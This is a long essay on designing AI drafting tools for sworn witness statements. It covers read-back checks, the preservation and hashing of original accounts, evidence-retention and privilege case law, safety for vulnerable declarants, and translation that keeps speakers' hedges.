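| Log every answer and correction, with her reason | Legal practice under Rule 30(e) |
| After an edit, repeat the process for the claims that changed | Reasoned: an edit can introduce new errors |

The tenant needs separate buttons for "No" and "I never said that". "No" means the claim is wrong, while "I never said that" means it may be right but didn't come from her. If the draft says her landlord knew she needed her pills, she may well believe it even though she never said it. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, she would probably click "yes".

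If the declarant says she is "not sure" about a claim when the draft is read back, the tool should stop questioning her about it, just as it does when she answers "I don't know" about a missing fact. It then restores her original words or, if there are none, removes the claim.

The log needs to show how each sentence reached its final form, because a witness may struggle to explain this later. In *AI in the family courts*, julia507 relays a report of *M v F*, a 2026 case in which lawyers questioned a witness at length about how AI had helped with a statement. The judge reportedly still wasn't clear about the process afterwards.

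### Three claims from the tenant's draft

Suppose three doubtful sentences have survived the earlier checks. A lawyer's edit has changed who saw the man with the drill, the tool has dropped "I think" from the sentence about the lock, and it has inferred that the tenant couldn't get to her pills. The read-back could go like this:

| | The drill | The lock | The pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's opening question | "You mentioned a man with a drill. How did you come to know about him?" | "What can you tell me about the lock?" | "You said your pills were inside. Tell me more about that." |
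| Her answer | "Dana told me." | "My key worked in the morning and not at night. They must have changed it." | "I couldn't take them that night." |
| The draft the tool then shows | "I saw a man with a drill." | "They changed the lock that day." | "I couldn't get to my pills." |
| Her original words, shown beside it | "Dana next door said she saw a man with a drill." | "It worked that morning, so I think they changed the lock that day." | "My pills were inside." |
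| The button she chooses | "I never said that" | "Not sure" | "Yes" |
| The corrected draft | "Dana next door told me she saw a man with a drill." | "It worked that morning, so I think they changed the lock that day." | "My pills were inside. I couldn't take them that night." |

She answers the question about the drill before she sees the lawyer's version. If the tool had shown her "I saw a man with a drill" first, she might have skimmed it, recognised the man and the drill, and clicked "yes".

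The change in her answer about the lock is harder to handle. She first said "I think they changed the lock" and now says "They must have changed it", which is firmer, although she has learned nothing new. The tool logs the new answer but keeps the original wording in the draft. If she wants the firmer version, the tool should ask what made her more certain and record the reason. A call from the locksmith would be a good reason, but having told the story several times would not.

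She agrees with the sentence about the pills, but the tool uses her own new words. They are more precise, and the log shows she gave them in answer to an open question during the read-back.

The tenant can review the remaining claims faster, reading a paragraph at a time with her original words alongside and stopping at any sentence she wants. If she can't read, the tool can play her recorded account before each part of the draft so she can compare the two.

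### Fatigue and the pull of fluent text

Restating every claim would wear most people out. In a statement with 60 claims, at a minute each, it would take an hour. If the AI inferred or altered 12 of them, restating only those would take 12 minutes. Repeating everything after each of five rounds of editing would require 300 answers, most of them about unchanged sentences, and by the end the declarant would probably be clicking "yes" without reading.

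The shortcut depends on the labels, and automatic checkers miss many unsupported claims, so an invented detail labelled "paraphrased" would get only the quicker review. The tool could reduce this risk by adding a few randomly chosen unflagged claims to the ones the declarant restates. It shouldn't plant false sentences to test whether she is paying attention, as Draft One can do with police officers. A false sentence plausible enough to test her might end up in her memory, and an obviously absurd one would show little about how carefully she read.

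Another problem is that fluent text can look more reliable than the declarant's own memory. Cochran argues that when people's memories are hazy, they may infer what they remember from what their statement says. A tenant who half remembers the evening and reads a numbered paragraph about it may assume she remembered it more clearly when she first described it to the tool. If she reread her original words, which included "maybe a bit later", she would see that she had been unsure. None of the studies above compared polished drafts with rough ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

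### Confirmation can raise confidence

Each time the tenant confirms a claim, she may become surer of it without becoming more accurate. Cochran cites a 1996 study by Shaw and McClure in which repeated questioning had this effect. The protocol adds to the risk because she in effect goes over each claim three times, when she restates it, compares it with the draft and chooses a button.

This is the main drawback of a careful read-back, and a tool can limit it but not remove it. The tool should go through the whole draft with the declarant once, then ask only about claims that change. It should not ask "Are you sure?" and, as in the interview, it should not praise the declarant's answers.

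Going over evidence repeatedly can also look like rehearsal. Lewis Silkin reports that in *R v FGD*, a 2026 criminal case, the Court of Appeal warned that nobody may coach a witness on the substance of her evidence by any means, including AI. The Civil Justice Council's final report describes using AI to generate or influence a statement's content as comparable to coaching. A question such as "How did you come to know about him?" is very different from telling a witness what to say, but the tenant would need the log to prove that the tool had asked nothing more.

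## Keeping the original account

A log of the interview and the read-back can help the tenant only if she can still produce it months later, along with the account it refers to. The witnesses in *Godwin* had no first drafts to show the judge. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article in the journal of the Queensland Law Society, advises law firms to keep the first draft if they use a chatbot to tidy a witness's evidence. The firm may later have to show that the process added no invented details.

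### What the record has to contain

The first draft is not enough for a proper comparison, because it can't show what the declarant said before it or what the tool asked her. A full record has six parts:

| What to keep | A question it can answer about the tenant |
|---|---|
| Her first account, as audio or as the text she typed | Did she say "maybe a bit later"? |
| Everything the tool said to her, including its comments | Did "landlord" come from her or from a question? |
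| Every draft | When did "I think" disappear? |
| Every correction, with who made it and why | Did she take out Dana, or did her lawyer? |
| The model's name and version, and all its instructions | Had anyone told it to sound persuasive? |
| The time of each entry and of each document she opened | Did she give the date before or after she saw the invoice? |

The instructions include any that the developer wrote and the tenant never sees. The drafts are still needed as well, because running the model again may not recreate a lost one. In *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), a speech to London solicitors, the Chancellor of the High Court pointed out that AI systems do not answer the same question in the same way every time.

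For typed accounts, the original should be the text the declarant first sends. A tool could also record the words she types and deletes before sending, but that would be intrusive, and people need room to think.

Software should save all this automatically, since people rarely know in advance which exchange will matter. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that an American judge treated the prompts an expert witness's team had used to choose her documents as part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

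### Why a transcript is not the original

If the tenant speaks her account, the recording is the original. A transcript is an interpretation, because a typist or a program has determined which sounds were words, who said them and where each sentence ended. If her voice rises at the end of "They changed the lock that day?", a transcript with a full stop turns her question into a claim. EFF raises a similar problem with police recordings, where someone may say "yeah" only to show that they are listening and an AI may treat it as agreement.

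Some speech recognition programs predict likely words, much as language models do, and can therefore invent a fluent phrase where the recording contains only silence or noise. The invented phrase looks like the rest of the transcript, so a reader would have to play the recording to find it.

Developers usually measure these programs by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a transcript of the tenant's 48-word account would contain about one error on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. The measure also weights every word equally, so losing "a" counts as much as losing "think".

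The Chancellor of the High Court says English courts are considering using AI to transcribe their hearings. However good AI transcription becomes, a drafting tool that deletes the audio after transcription discards the declarant's original account.

### What a hash can show

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash usually written as 64 characters, whether the file contains one sentence or an hour of audio. The same file always produces the same hash, but deleting "maybe" from the tenant's account would produce a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

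A tool can use a hash to show that it hasn't altered her account:

1. When it locks the account, it calculates the hash.
2. It sends the hash, but not the account, to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the time and signs the result digitally.
3. If someone later disputes the account, anyone who has the file can calculate its hash again. If the two hashes match, the file is the same one that existed at the time on the stamp.

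The outside service matters because anyone able to change a file could also replace a hash stored beside it. To protect a whole log, the tool can include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that removing one from the middle would break the chain. Someone could still delete the last few entries, so the tool should also timestamp the final hash after every session.

A matching hash does not show that the tenant wrote the account, that it is true, or that it was her first version. She could have recorded five versions and stamped only the last, or practised with a different chatbot beforehand.

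Converting the audio to another format changes its hash without changing a word the declarant said, so a mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering. The tool should therefore leave the original file alone and work on copies.

### How a record saved a trial

An English rape case shows why an early account and a record of AI exchanges can both matter. The complainant, the only prosecution witness, was questioned about where they had been that evening. The next day they brought screenshots from their cloud storage, and the trial judge ordered a full download of their phone.

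The download included two documents, which contained a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. According to the introduction, the material would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant said, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court".

The judge decided that this was coaching and stayed (halted) the case. The defence had argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. On 4 June 2026, in *R v FGD* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial.

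The complainant's evidence in chief was a police interview, recorded soon after they first went to the police and apparently years before they used AI. If so, the AI could have affected only their answers in cross-examination, and a jury could compare those with the answers the AI had suggested. The Court of Appeal added that coaching is dangerous partly because it usually happens in private, without a full record. In this case, the jury could see everything the AI had provided.

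That record was still incomplete because nobody knew what the complainant had asked the AI to do. Asking for likely questions is different from asking for better answers. The defence also did not accept that AI had written the documents. A log of the prompts might have settled both questions.

The judges still said in the ruling that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that a court might have to consider excluding evidence in an extreme case. They also left it to a jury to decide whether the AI had influenced the complainant's answers.

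The tenant's nearest equivalent to the police interview is the account she gives before the tool asks any follow-up questions. A judge with that account and a full log could compare what she said before and after the tool became involved.

### A legal duty to keep the first draft

Police departments have already faced the question of whether to keep AI drafts. In July 2025, EFF reported that Axon had deliberately designed Draft One not to store them. An Axon product manager had said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a report that an officer writes and revises alone.

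Draft One's audit log recorded only events such as an officer requesting a draft or signing the disclosure. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list which reports had used Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because its reports included a disclosure that staff could search for.

California then made keeping the first draft a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill known as SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The resulting law, *Penal Code section 13663*, has been in the state's code since 1 January 2026. When police use AI to write all or part of an official report, it imposes these duties:

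- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part".
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and any video or audio footage used.

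The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Comparing it with the signed report would show what the officer changed overall, but not the order of the edits. An early version of the bill, published by the California Legislature, would have required agencies to keep every draft. The final version doesn't mention the AI's instructions. It requires agencies to identify the footage, but nothing in this section of the law requires them to keep it. Without the footage, nobody can tell whether the first draft was accurate.

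Under the California Penal Code, a draft does not count as the officer's statement unless it becomes the official report. A drafting tool for sworn statements could similarly mark every unsigned draft as text that the declarant has not adopted. Otherwise, the landlord's lawyer might question the tenant about the word "knowingly" as though she had said it.

Before the bill passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One couldn't comply with it as then designed. California agencies can therefore use Draft One lawfully only if there is now a way to save the first draft. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the bill in a California Senate press release, arguing that police narratives too often become "the default truth". Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI help.

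SB 524 applies only to police, and copying it for affidavits would leave out the most important document, the declarant's original account. If the tenant kept only the draft about 3 March and the version she signed, a judge could see what she corrected but not what she originally said.

### When the opponent asks for the record

A complete record can help the other side. The landlord's lawyer would want to see any answer the tenant later changed and any questions she asked about the weak points in her case.

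American law has two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers material prepared for litigation. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results when they applied these protections to AI chats.

In New York, Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defences. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. He found that the chats were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the chats were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' data with third parties. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. They were not work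 product either, because his lawyers had not prepared or requested them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

Sohyon Warner was suing in Michigan without a lawyer, and the defendants wanted all documents about her use of AI. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request because it was late. He would have denied it even if it had been on time, because the federal civil rule on work product protects material that a party prepares for herself. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons" and said that using ChatGPT did not waive this protection. Only disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, would waive it.

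The decisions conflict less than they seem to. As Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery* explains, the civil rule covers a party's own preparation, whereas courts in criminal cases have concentrated on protecting lawyers' thinking. Crowell (2026), a law firm that tracks these rulings, and Gregg and Clinton (2026), in *AI Discovery After Heppner*, describe three later civil cases:

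| Case in 2026 | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan v. V2X, Colorado, 30 March | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The judge protected his AI work but made him name the tool |
| Assini v. Hayward, New York, 4 June | A defendant without a lawyer | The judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the defendant's prompts |
| Fontainebleau v. Boteach, Florida, 21 October | A defendant | The judge refused blanket protection, so the defendant must justify withholding each document |

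These decisions are encouraging for the tenant, but her original account may be harder to protect than her plans for the case. According to EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026), the judge in *Morgan* compared such AI use to "confidential, strategy-laden" work. Her account of what happened at the door contains no strategy. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) says a prompt that only restates facts is less likely to qualify for protection.

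*Warner* contains a similar warning. The judge let the companies withhold their lawyers' reports on witness interviews, but he first satisfied himself that no witness had given a written, recorded or word-for-word statement. This suggests that the exact record a drafting tool needs may be harder to withhold than a lawyer's notes.

The tenant could also lose protection by using the record herself. Katten describes two copyright cases in which parties relied on AI output in court filings and had to hand over the related prompts. If she files part of her log to show that her statement is faithful, she should expect the landlord to ask for the rest.

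Deleting the log is risky. Katten advises parties to keep relevant prompts and outputs once they have a duty to preserve evidence for a case. A court will probably treat a chat history as under the declarant's control if she can log in and retrieve it.

English law is less settled. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege for legal advice beyond lawyers to other advisers, such as tax accountants, though the Chancellor of the High Court has noted that asking ChatGPT about a legal problem can look just like consulting a lawyer. Privilege also requires confidentiality, and a tribunal decided in November 2025 that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The Chancellor thought that nobody could assume these systems were confidential, though there might be more to say about how they handle data. He found it hard to see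 how a lawyer's use of a secure system would affect a client's privilege.

### When the record puts the declarant in danger

For someone escaping abuse, the greatest danger may be that the abuser reads the record without going to court to get it. Suppose the man who changed the lock is the tenant's former partner and still knows the passcode to her tablet. He could find her account, her questions about court orders and the address where she is staying. Even a notification that her affidavit is ready could warn him.

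Disclosure through the courts can be intrusive too. In *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal warned that complainants in sexual cases who use AI may expose more of their online activity to investigation. It was concerned about the breadth of the phone download, although the download had uncovered highly relevant documents. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that a growing number of Americans have had their private chatbot conversations made public in court.

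A tool for people at risk should turn off notifications, leave nothing on a shared device and store contact details separately from the declarant's account. The interview is harder to make safe. Inviting the declarant to report everything helps her remember, but she may also mention her children, her health or a friend who is hiding her, and the tool will have a permanent record of it. Before she starts, the tool should show her what it will keep and who might see it, even if that makes her account less complete.

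### Where to keep it

There are three realistic places to keep the record, and each has a serious drawback:

| Who keeps it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's provider keeps everything | The declarant can't lose it or quietly remove awkward parts | An opponent can try to get it from the provider, and a security breach could expose it |
| A lawyer keeps it under privilege | It has the best chance of staying confidential | The judge may never see it, and many declarants have no lawyer |
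| Only the declarant keeps it | She has the most control over who reads it | She may lose it, edit it or leave it where someone can find it |

If the tenant has a lawyer, the lawyer should keep the full record, choose a secure AI tool, and tell the tenant to use it. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff suggested that an AI system might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed the client to use it.

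A tenant without a lawyer should keep the record herself, in an encrypted file that only she can open, with a backup somewhere safe. That works only if the AI provider doesn't keep its own copy. Deleting the chat may not remove that copy. Katten recounts that in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat output that users had asked it to delete.

A timestamped hash makes this option more credible. The tenant could give the hash to the landlord's lawyer when she files her statement, without revealing her original account. If the lawyer later claimed she had rewritten that account, she could produce the file and show that it matched the hash. She could still withhold a file that hurt her case, although a court might order her to produce it.

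She should also keep her account separate from her legal research. If she describes the lock and asks how to beat her landlord in the same chat, she may not be able to show a judge the description without revealing the question.

The record should be kept for as long as anyone can rely on the statement, including on appeal, much as California requires the draft of a police report to be kept as long as the report itself. After that, the tenant should be able to have every copy deleted.

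## When the declarant needs help with words

A saved account protects the tenant only if she could give one and can read the draft well enough to check it. Some declarants can't, perhaps because they read poorly, have a learning disability, speak little of the court's language, or remember a traumatic event only in pieces. Telling them to write their own statements would leave many with nothing usable.

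People without lawyers already get this help from AI. Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* quotes Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, as saying that almost every litigant in person now uses AI. This is his impression rather than a count. Official guidance for judges, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, also accepts that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have.

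### Who a strict rule favours

Strictly requiring declarants to use their own words favours educated witnesses over equally honest ones with less schooling. A confident graduate can write her own statement in an evening, and it will probably read well, but someone who left school at twelve can follow the rule exactly and still produce a page that a judge can't understand. People who can afford lawyers have always had help, because their lawyers write most of the sentences.

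Cathy Wrigglesworth, a solicitor in Stockport, says that expecting people with no legal training to write their own statements is "a fast track to disaster", especially if they are accused of fraud. The London law firm Hodge Jones & Allen also writes, in *When Best Practice Creates Barriers*, that some legal aid clients struggle to write in full sentences and put events in date order, as litigation requires.

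The claimant in Correia v Williams (2022) was Portuguese and not fluent in English. Osborne Clarke's *How should evidence be taken from witnesses who do not speak English* explains that he gave his account in Portuguese to a solicitor who also spoke it, but the solicitor drafted the statement in English. Since 2020, Practice Direction 32 has required a statement to be in the witness's own language, so he had no evidence he could rely on, and the court dismissed his claim. Wrigglesworth quotes Mr Justice Garnham's reason, that nobody could be confident such a statement was the witness's evidence and not the drafter's. On that reasoning, the statement would have been unusable even if the solicitor had changed nothing.

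The practice direction requires a statement to be in the witness's own words only "if practicable", but that exception doesn't apply to the requirement that it be in her own language. A court therefore has more room to excuse a statement phrased by a lawyer than one a lawyer wrote in English when that isn't the witness's language.

Judges also have reasons to welcome AI help. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that the Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told peers that many judges find AI-assisted submissions shorter and easier to digest. Submissions are arguments, so making them clearer improves them, but a witness statement can become shorter and easier to digest because someone removed the witness's doubts.

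### When the signer can't explain the statement

Shan Parker, a family barrister, describes a final hearing at which one of the first questions in cross-examination was whether AI had helped the witness prepare the statement. The witness said yes, but couldn't properly explain significant parts of the statement, so the court was in effect hearing the witness's own position for the first time. Parker points out that such a witness can seem evasive or unreliable without having tried to mislead anyone. This is one barrister's account of one hearing, but it seriously challenges the access argument, because the polished statement left the witness worse off than a clumsy one might have.

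Human drafters cause the same problem. Civil Litigation Brief's *Actions of two claimants struck out* (2024) describes a claim by seven people who alleged sexual and financial abuse by a religious leader. One claimant confirmed his English statement in court, but cross-examination revealed that he spoke no English and couldn't read or write in any language. The court struck out two of the claimants' actions over their English statements, which somebody else had prepared, so those two lost the chance to prove their allegations.

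A court may be lenient when a witness doesn't understand every word of his statement. *The "Legal Minefield" of Witness Statements for Multi-Lingual Witnesses* (Davies, 2022) describes Bahia v Sidhu, which involved a businessman who normally spoke a mixture of English and Punjabi. His solicitors wrote his statements in English and recorded that they had explained certain words to him, but he admitted in court that there were still "many" words he didn't understand. The judge thought the statements were overly "lawyered" and found that the second one didn't clearly show what the businessman remembered. But the judge also found him honest, accepted that the solicitors had faced a difficult choice of language, and decided that nobody had seriously breached the rules.

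These cases suggest that, before the declarant signs, a tool could pick out each term in the draft that she hadn't used and ask her what it means. If the tenant can't explain "deprived of possession", the tool should go back to "I couldn't get in". It shouldn't teach her the definition, since she might then recite it in court without being able to answer a follow-up question.

### Which help leaves the evidence intact

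Help can make the process easier for the declarant to understand, or make her words easier for the court to read. Tools can be generous with the first kind. A tool can read its questions aloud, put them in simpler language, and explain that she could be in serious trouble if she signs something she doesn't believe. None of this touches what she says in reply. The second kind needs much more care:

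| Help | Effect on her evidence | Safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading her words or the draft aloud | None, if the tool reads every word | Read slowly, without comments or emphasis |
| Correcting spelling | Usually none | Ask her if the misspelling could be either of two words |
| Putting events in order | None, if she knows the order and agrees to it | Play back each event and let her arrange them |
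| Simplifying her sentences | Disputed, because a simpler word may claim more | Simplify the question and keep her answer |
| Summarising | Disputed, because someone has to choose what matters | Keep the full account and let her decide what to cut |
| Smoothing a fragmented account | Disputed, because links between events are facts too | Leave the gaps and say that they are gaps |

Under the Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration, AI that puts events in order might still count as influence.

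Even a spelling correction can change the meaning of a statement. If a tenant writes "I brought a new lock", she may mean that she carried one to the flat or that she bought one, since people often confuse "brought" and "bought". A spellchecker won't flag "brought", and an AI asked to correct her English may choose one meaning without asking her.

Simplifying a declarant's words risks changing the claim. Suppose a tenant with a learning disability says, "He done the lock so I was stuck out." An AI might change this to "He changed the lock to keep me out," which adds a claim about his purpose when she described only the result. "He did the lock, so I was stuck outside" fixes the grammar and keeps her claim, though a court could understand the original.

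### Accounts that come in pieces

A trauma survivor may remember a smell exactly and have no idea what day it was, or tell the end before the beginning. Suppose the man who changed the lock was the tenant's violent former partner, and she says:

> The key. It wouldn't turn. There was paint, I could smell paint. He was in there. Then I was down on the street. I don't know about the stairs.

An AI trained on orderly stories will tend to supply what is missing:

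> When my key would not turn, I smelled fresh paint and realised he was inside, so I ran down the stairs to the street.

This version is easier to follow and still close to what she said, but it adds four claims: that the paint was fresh, that the smell made her realise at that moment that he was inside, that she ran, and that she left because he was there. If his lawyer asks how she got down the stairs, she can only say that she doesn't remember, and she will seem to be taking back part of her sworn evidence.

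A better draft would give each piece its own short paragraph and include her sentence about the stairs. The tool could ask, "How do you know he was in there?" and record her answer, even if she says she doesn't know. The statement could begin, "I remember this in pieces and I'm not sure of the order," if she agrees that's true. She should also be able to stop, skip a question and come back another day.

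The judge still needs to know the order of events. A lawyer can set it out in a chronology, a separate list that the Civil Justice Council groups with advocacy documents rather than evidence. If the order turns out to be wrong, the lawyer can correct the chronology without changing the tenant's evidence.

None of this means that a broken account is more likely to be true. People can lose the order of events through drink, distraction or the passage of time, and a liar can be vague on purpose. The drafter should therefore let the court see the account as the tenant gave it, without adding "because of my trauma" unless she gives that explanation herself. If the cause matters, a clinician can give evidence about it.

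### Translating a statement

When a declarant in an English civil case speaks another language, the English text the judge reads is a translation of her statement. Pump Court Chambers' *Foreign language clients* (2023) sets out the procedure under Practice Direction 32. The statement is in the declarant's own language, including the sentence declaring that she believes the facts in it. The party relying on the statement has it translated and files the original with the translation. The translator signs the original and certifies that the translation is accurate. According to 18 St John Street Chambers' *An urgent update on foreign language statements*, the statement must also record whether an interpreter took part and give the date of translation.

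Criminal practice is similar. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, calls for the witness to sign a statement in the foreign language.

Drafting a statement in English before it exists in the witness's own language can hide the substance of a case. In NN v ZZ, a 2013 family case, the judge held that a statement by someone who doesn't speak English must exist in the witness's language before anyone translates it. Financial Remedies Journal's *M & R (Children) (Refusal of Legal Aid Costs)* (2025) describes a later case in which a court returned to this principle. A mother's allegations were more serious than the court had understood, and she had to ask for an adjournment to file evidence that matched them.

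Under Practice Direction 57AC, a witness's own language is any language she speaks fluently enough to give oral evidence in, including under cross-examination, even if it isn't her first (Hodge Jones & Allen). In Afzal v UK Insurance, the High Court took a similarly practical view of a multilingual claimant and held that a breach of the rules doesn't automatically exclude a statement (Lawson, *CPR Witness Statements*, 2023). A drafting tool shouldn't assume that a witness who can chat in English could also be cross-examined in it. It could ask which language she would want to answer a lawyer's questions in.

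A declarant's meaning can change when her account is turned into a statement in her language, and again when that statement is translated into English. The translator's certificate confirms only that the English matches the statement she signed. A tool therefore has to compare her original account with the statement in her language, and then that statement with the English.

### What the Council decided on machine translation

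In February, the Civil Justice Council suggested letting people file translations made by publicly available programs if they named the program. It didn't want to discourage people who couldn't pay a translator, and it reasoned that the other side could check the translation by running the original through the same program. It also considered allowing only lawyers to do this, but thought that too restrictive.

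According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Council concluded in its final report in October that AI translation needs no new substantive rules, but that every translation should still have a certificate of accuracy from a professional human translator. Gowling WLG add that the Council wants the rules amended to make clear that this requirement covers AI translations. A declarant may therefore use AI to translate a statement, but a person must check the translation and take responsibility for it.

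The October position is better for accuracy. A program that drops a hedge will probably drop it again on a second run, and the landlord's lawyer may have no reason to complain about a translation that makes the tenant look overconfident, so someone who reads both languages has to check it.

The cost of interpretation and translation falls on people who can least afford it. Wrigglesworth writes that they can run into thousands of pounds, which the losing side generally doesn't have to repay, while some injury claims are worth as little as £240. Almost 200,000 people in the UK speak Chittagonian, for example, but she writes that few of them will find a solicitor who speaks it and practises in the right area of law. Having a translator check a machine's draft may cost less than translating from scratch, but a hurried translator could approve a fluent draft too easily.

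### A hedge with no word of its own

Suppose the tenant gives her account in Spanish. Two of her hedges are in the verbs, and one sentence leaves open details that English tends to fill in:

| What she says | Careful translation | What a poor translation does |
|---|---|---|
| "Serían las seis cuando llegué, o un poco más" | "It was probably about six when I got home, or a little later" | "It was six when I got home" removes her doubt |
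| "Habrán cambiado la cerradura ese día" | "They probably changed the lock that day" | "They changed the lock that day" turns her guess into a fact |
| "Me había escrito por el alquiler" | "[He or she] had written to me about the rent" | "He had texted me about the rent" picks a man and a text message |

"Serían" is a form of the verb "to be" that Spanish speakers use to guess about the past. "Eran las seis" ("it was six o'clock") would state the time as a fact. Software that preserves expressions of uncertainty by looking for words like "creo" ("I think") or "quizás" ("maybe") would find nothing to preserve in either of the first two sentences.

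The third sentence has no hedge, but Spanish doesn't require the tenant to say whether the writer was a man or a woman, and "escrito" could refer to a letter or a text. English makes it hard for a translator to leave either point open. The tool should ask the tenant who wrote to her and how, then add her answer to the Spanish statement before anyone translates it.

In some languages, the verb can show how the speaker learned something. A Turkish speaker can use the ending *-miş* to show that she inferred something or heard about it. If the translator writes only "they changed the lock", the English reader may think she saw it happen.

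The list of facts and hedges should therefore be in the declarant's language and include any doubt that a verb form expresses. The translator could mark the English words that express each entry, then recheck any entry with nothing beside it. Sometimes there won't be an exact match. "They must have changed the lock" would also be a defensible translation of "habrán cambiado", but it sounds surer than "probably". If the difference matters, the translator should ask the declarant how sure she was and add a note, because the English wording alone can't show this.

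### Asylum declarations

An asylum declaration is an applicant's written account of why she fears returning to her country. In the United States, officials will compare it with what she says, often through an interpreter, at interviews and hearings. She may also have no lawyer and need to describe violence, so all the difficulties above can arise in one document.

Under section 1158(b)(1)(B)(iii) of title 8 of the U.S. Code, the decision-maker must consider all the circumstances, but may find an asylum applicant not credible because of inconsistencies between her statements, even if they don't go to the heart of her claim. A wrong date can therefore count against her even when everyone agrees that the date is unimportant.

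Suppose an applicant says soldiers came to his house "in the rainy season, I don't know the month". An AI writes "on 14 June 2024" in an English declaration, which he signs but can't read. A year later a judge asks when the soldiers came, and he says, "Maybe August." His account hasn't changed, but his testimony now contradicts his declaration. The judge could accept that the date came from the drafting, but the law doesn't require the judge to.

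The risk grows with each added detail. Suppose, for illustration, that a draft contains five invented details, and each has an independent 10% chance of conflicting with something the declarant says later. The chance of at least one conflict is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A more detailed declaration also gives an official more to test, and the declarant can defend only the details he remembers.

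Such a mismatch arose, with less at stake, in an English Employment Tribunal case, *Mr M Ali v Cordant Cleaning Limited*. The claimant confirmed that his statement needed no changes, then said through an interpreter that he hadn't received a particular letter, although the statement mentioned that he had. The tribunal recorded this as an apparent inconsistency. It could have come from the drafting, the interpreting, a lapse of memory or a lie, and a tribunal can't easily tell which without a record of his first account.

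An applicant's lawyer should check the declaration for conflicts with earlier interviews before filing it. If there is a conflict, the lawyer had better ask the applicant about it openly and include his answer, such as "At the airport I said it was summer. I meant the rainy season." Changing the new document to match the old ones would give him another sentence he can't explain. If he doesn't know why the accounts differ, the declaration can say so.

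### Tools for people without lawyers

Guided interviews are the most established software for people in this position. Suffolk University's Legal Innovation and Technology Lab, in Boston, builds them for court forms, and they work much like Docassemble. A person who would be overwhelmed by a six-page form may be able to answer a series of short questions, and can hear them read aloud if the tool allows it.

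The declarant usually needs a free text box to describe what happened on a particular evening, and the tool should copy in what she types or says without improving it. An AI could help more safely by rephrasing a question she doesn't understand. The developer would still have to test the rephrased questions, since "Did anyone give you notice?" can easily become "Did he warn you?", which means something different.

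Completion rates don't show whether such tools produce faithful statements, because a tool that invented every missing date would still do very well on them. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that the justice system assesses AI by operational efficiency and not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Besides measuring completion, developers should count invented claims and ask a sample of users to explain their statements without looking at them.

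Litigants in person in England are still waiting for guidance on this. They were outside the Civil Justice Council's remit, but so many people raised the subject that the Council recommended working on guidance "as a matter of urgency", Legal Futures reports. If the committee adopts the proposed witness declaration unchanged, a tenant who can barely write couldn't sign it if AI had composed her sentences, though a tenant with a solicitor could sign if the solicitor had composed them. With guidance that listed reading aloud, dictation and spelling correction as permitted help, she would at least know what she can safely use.
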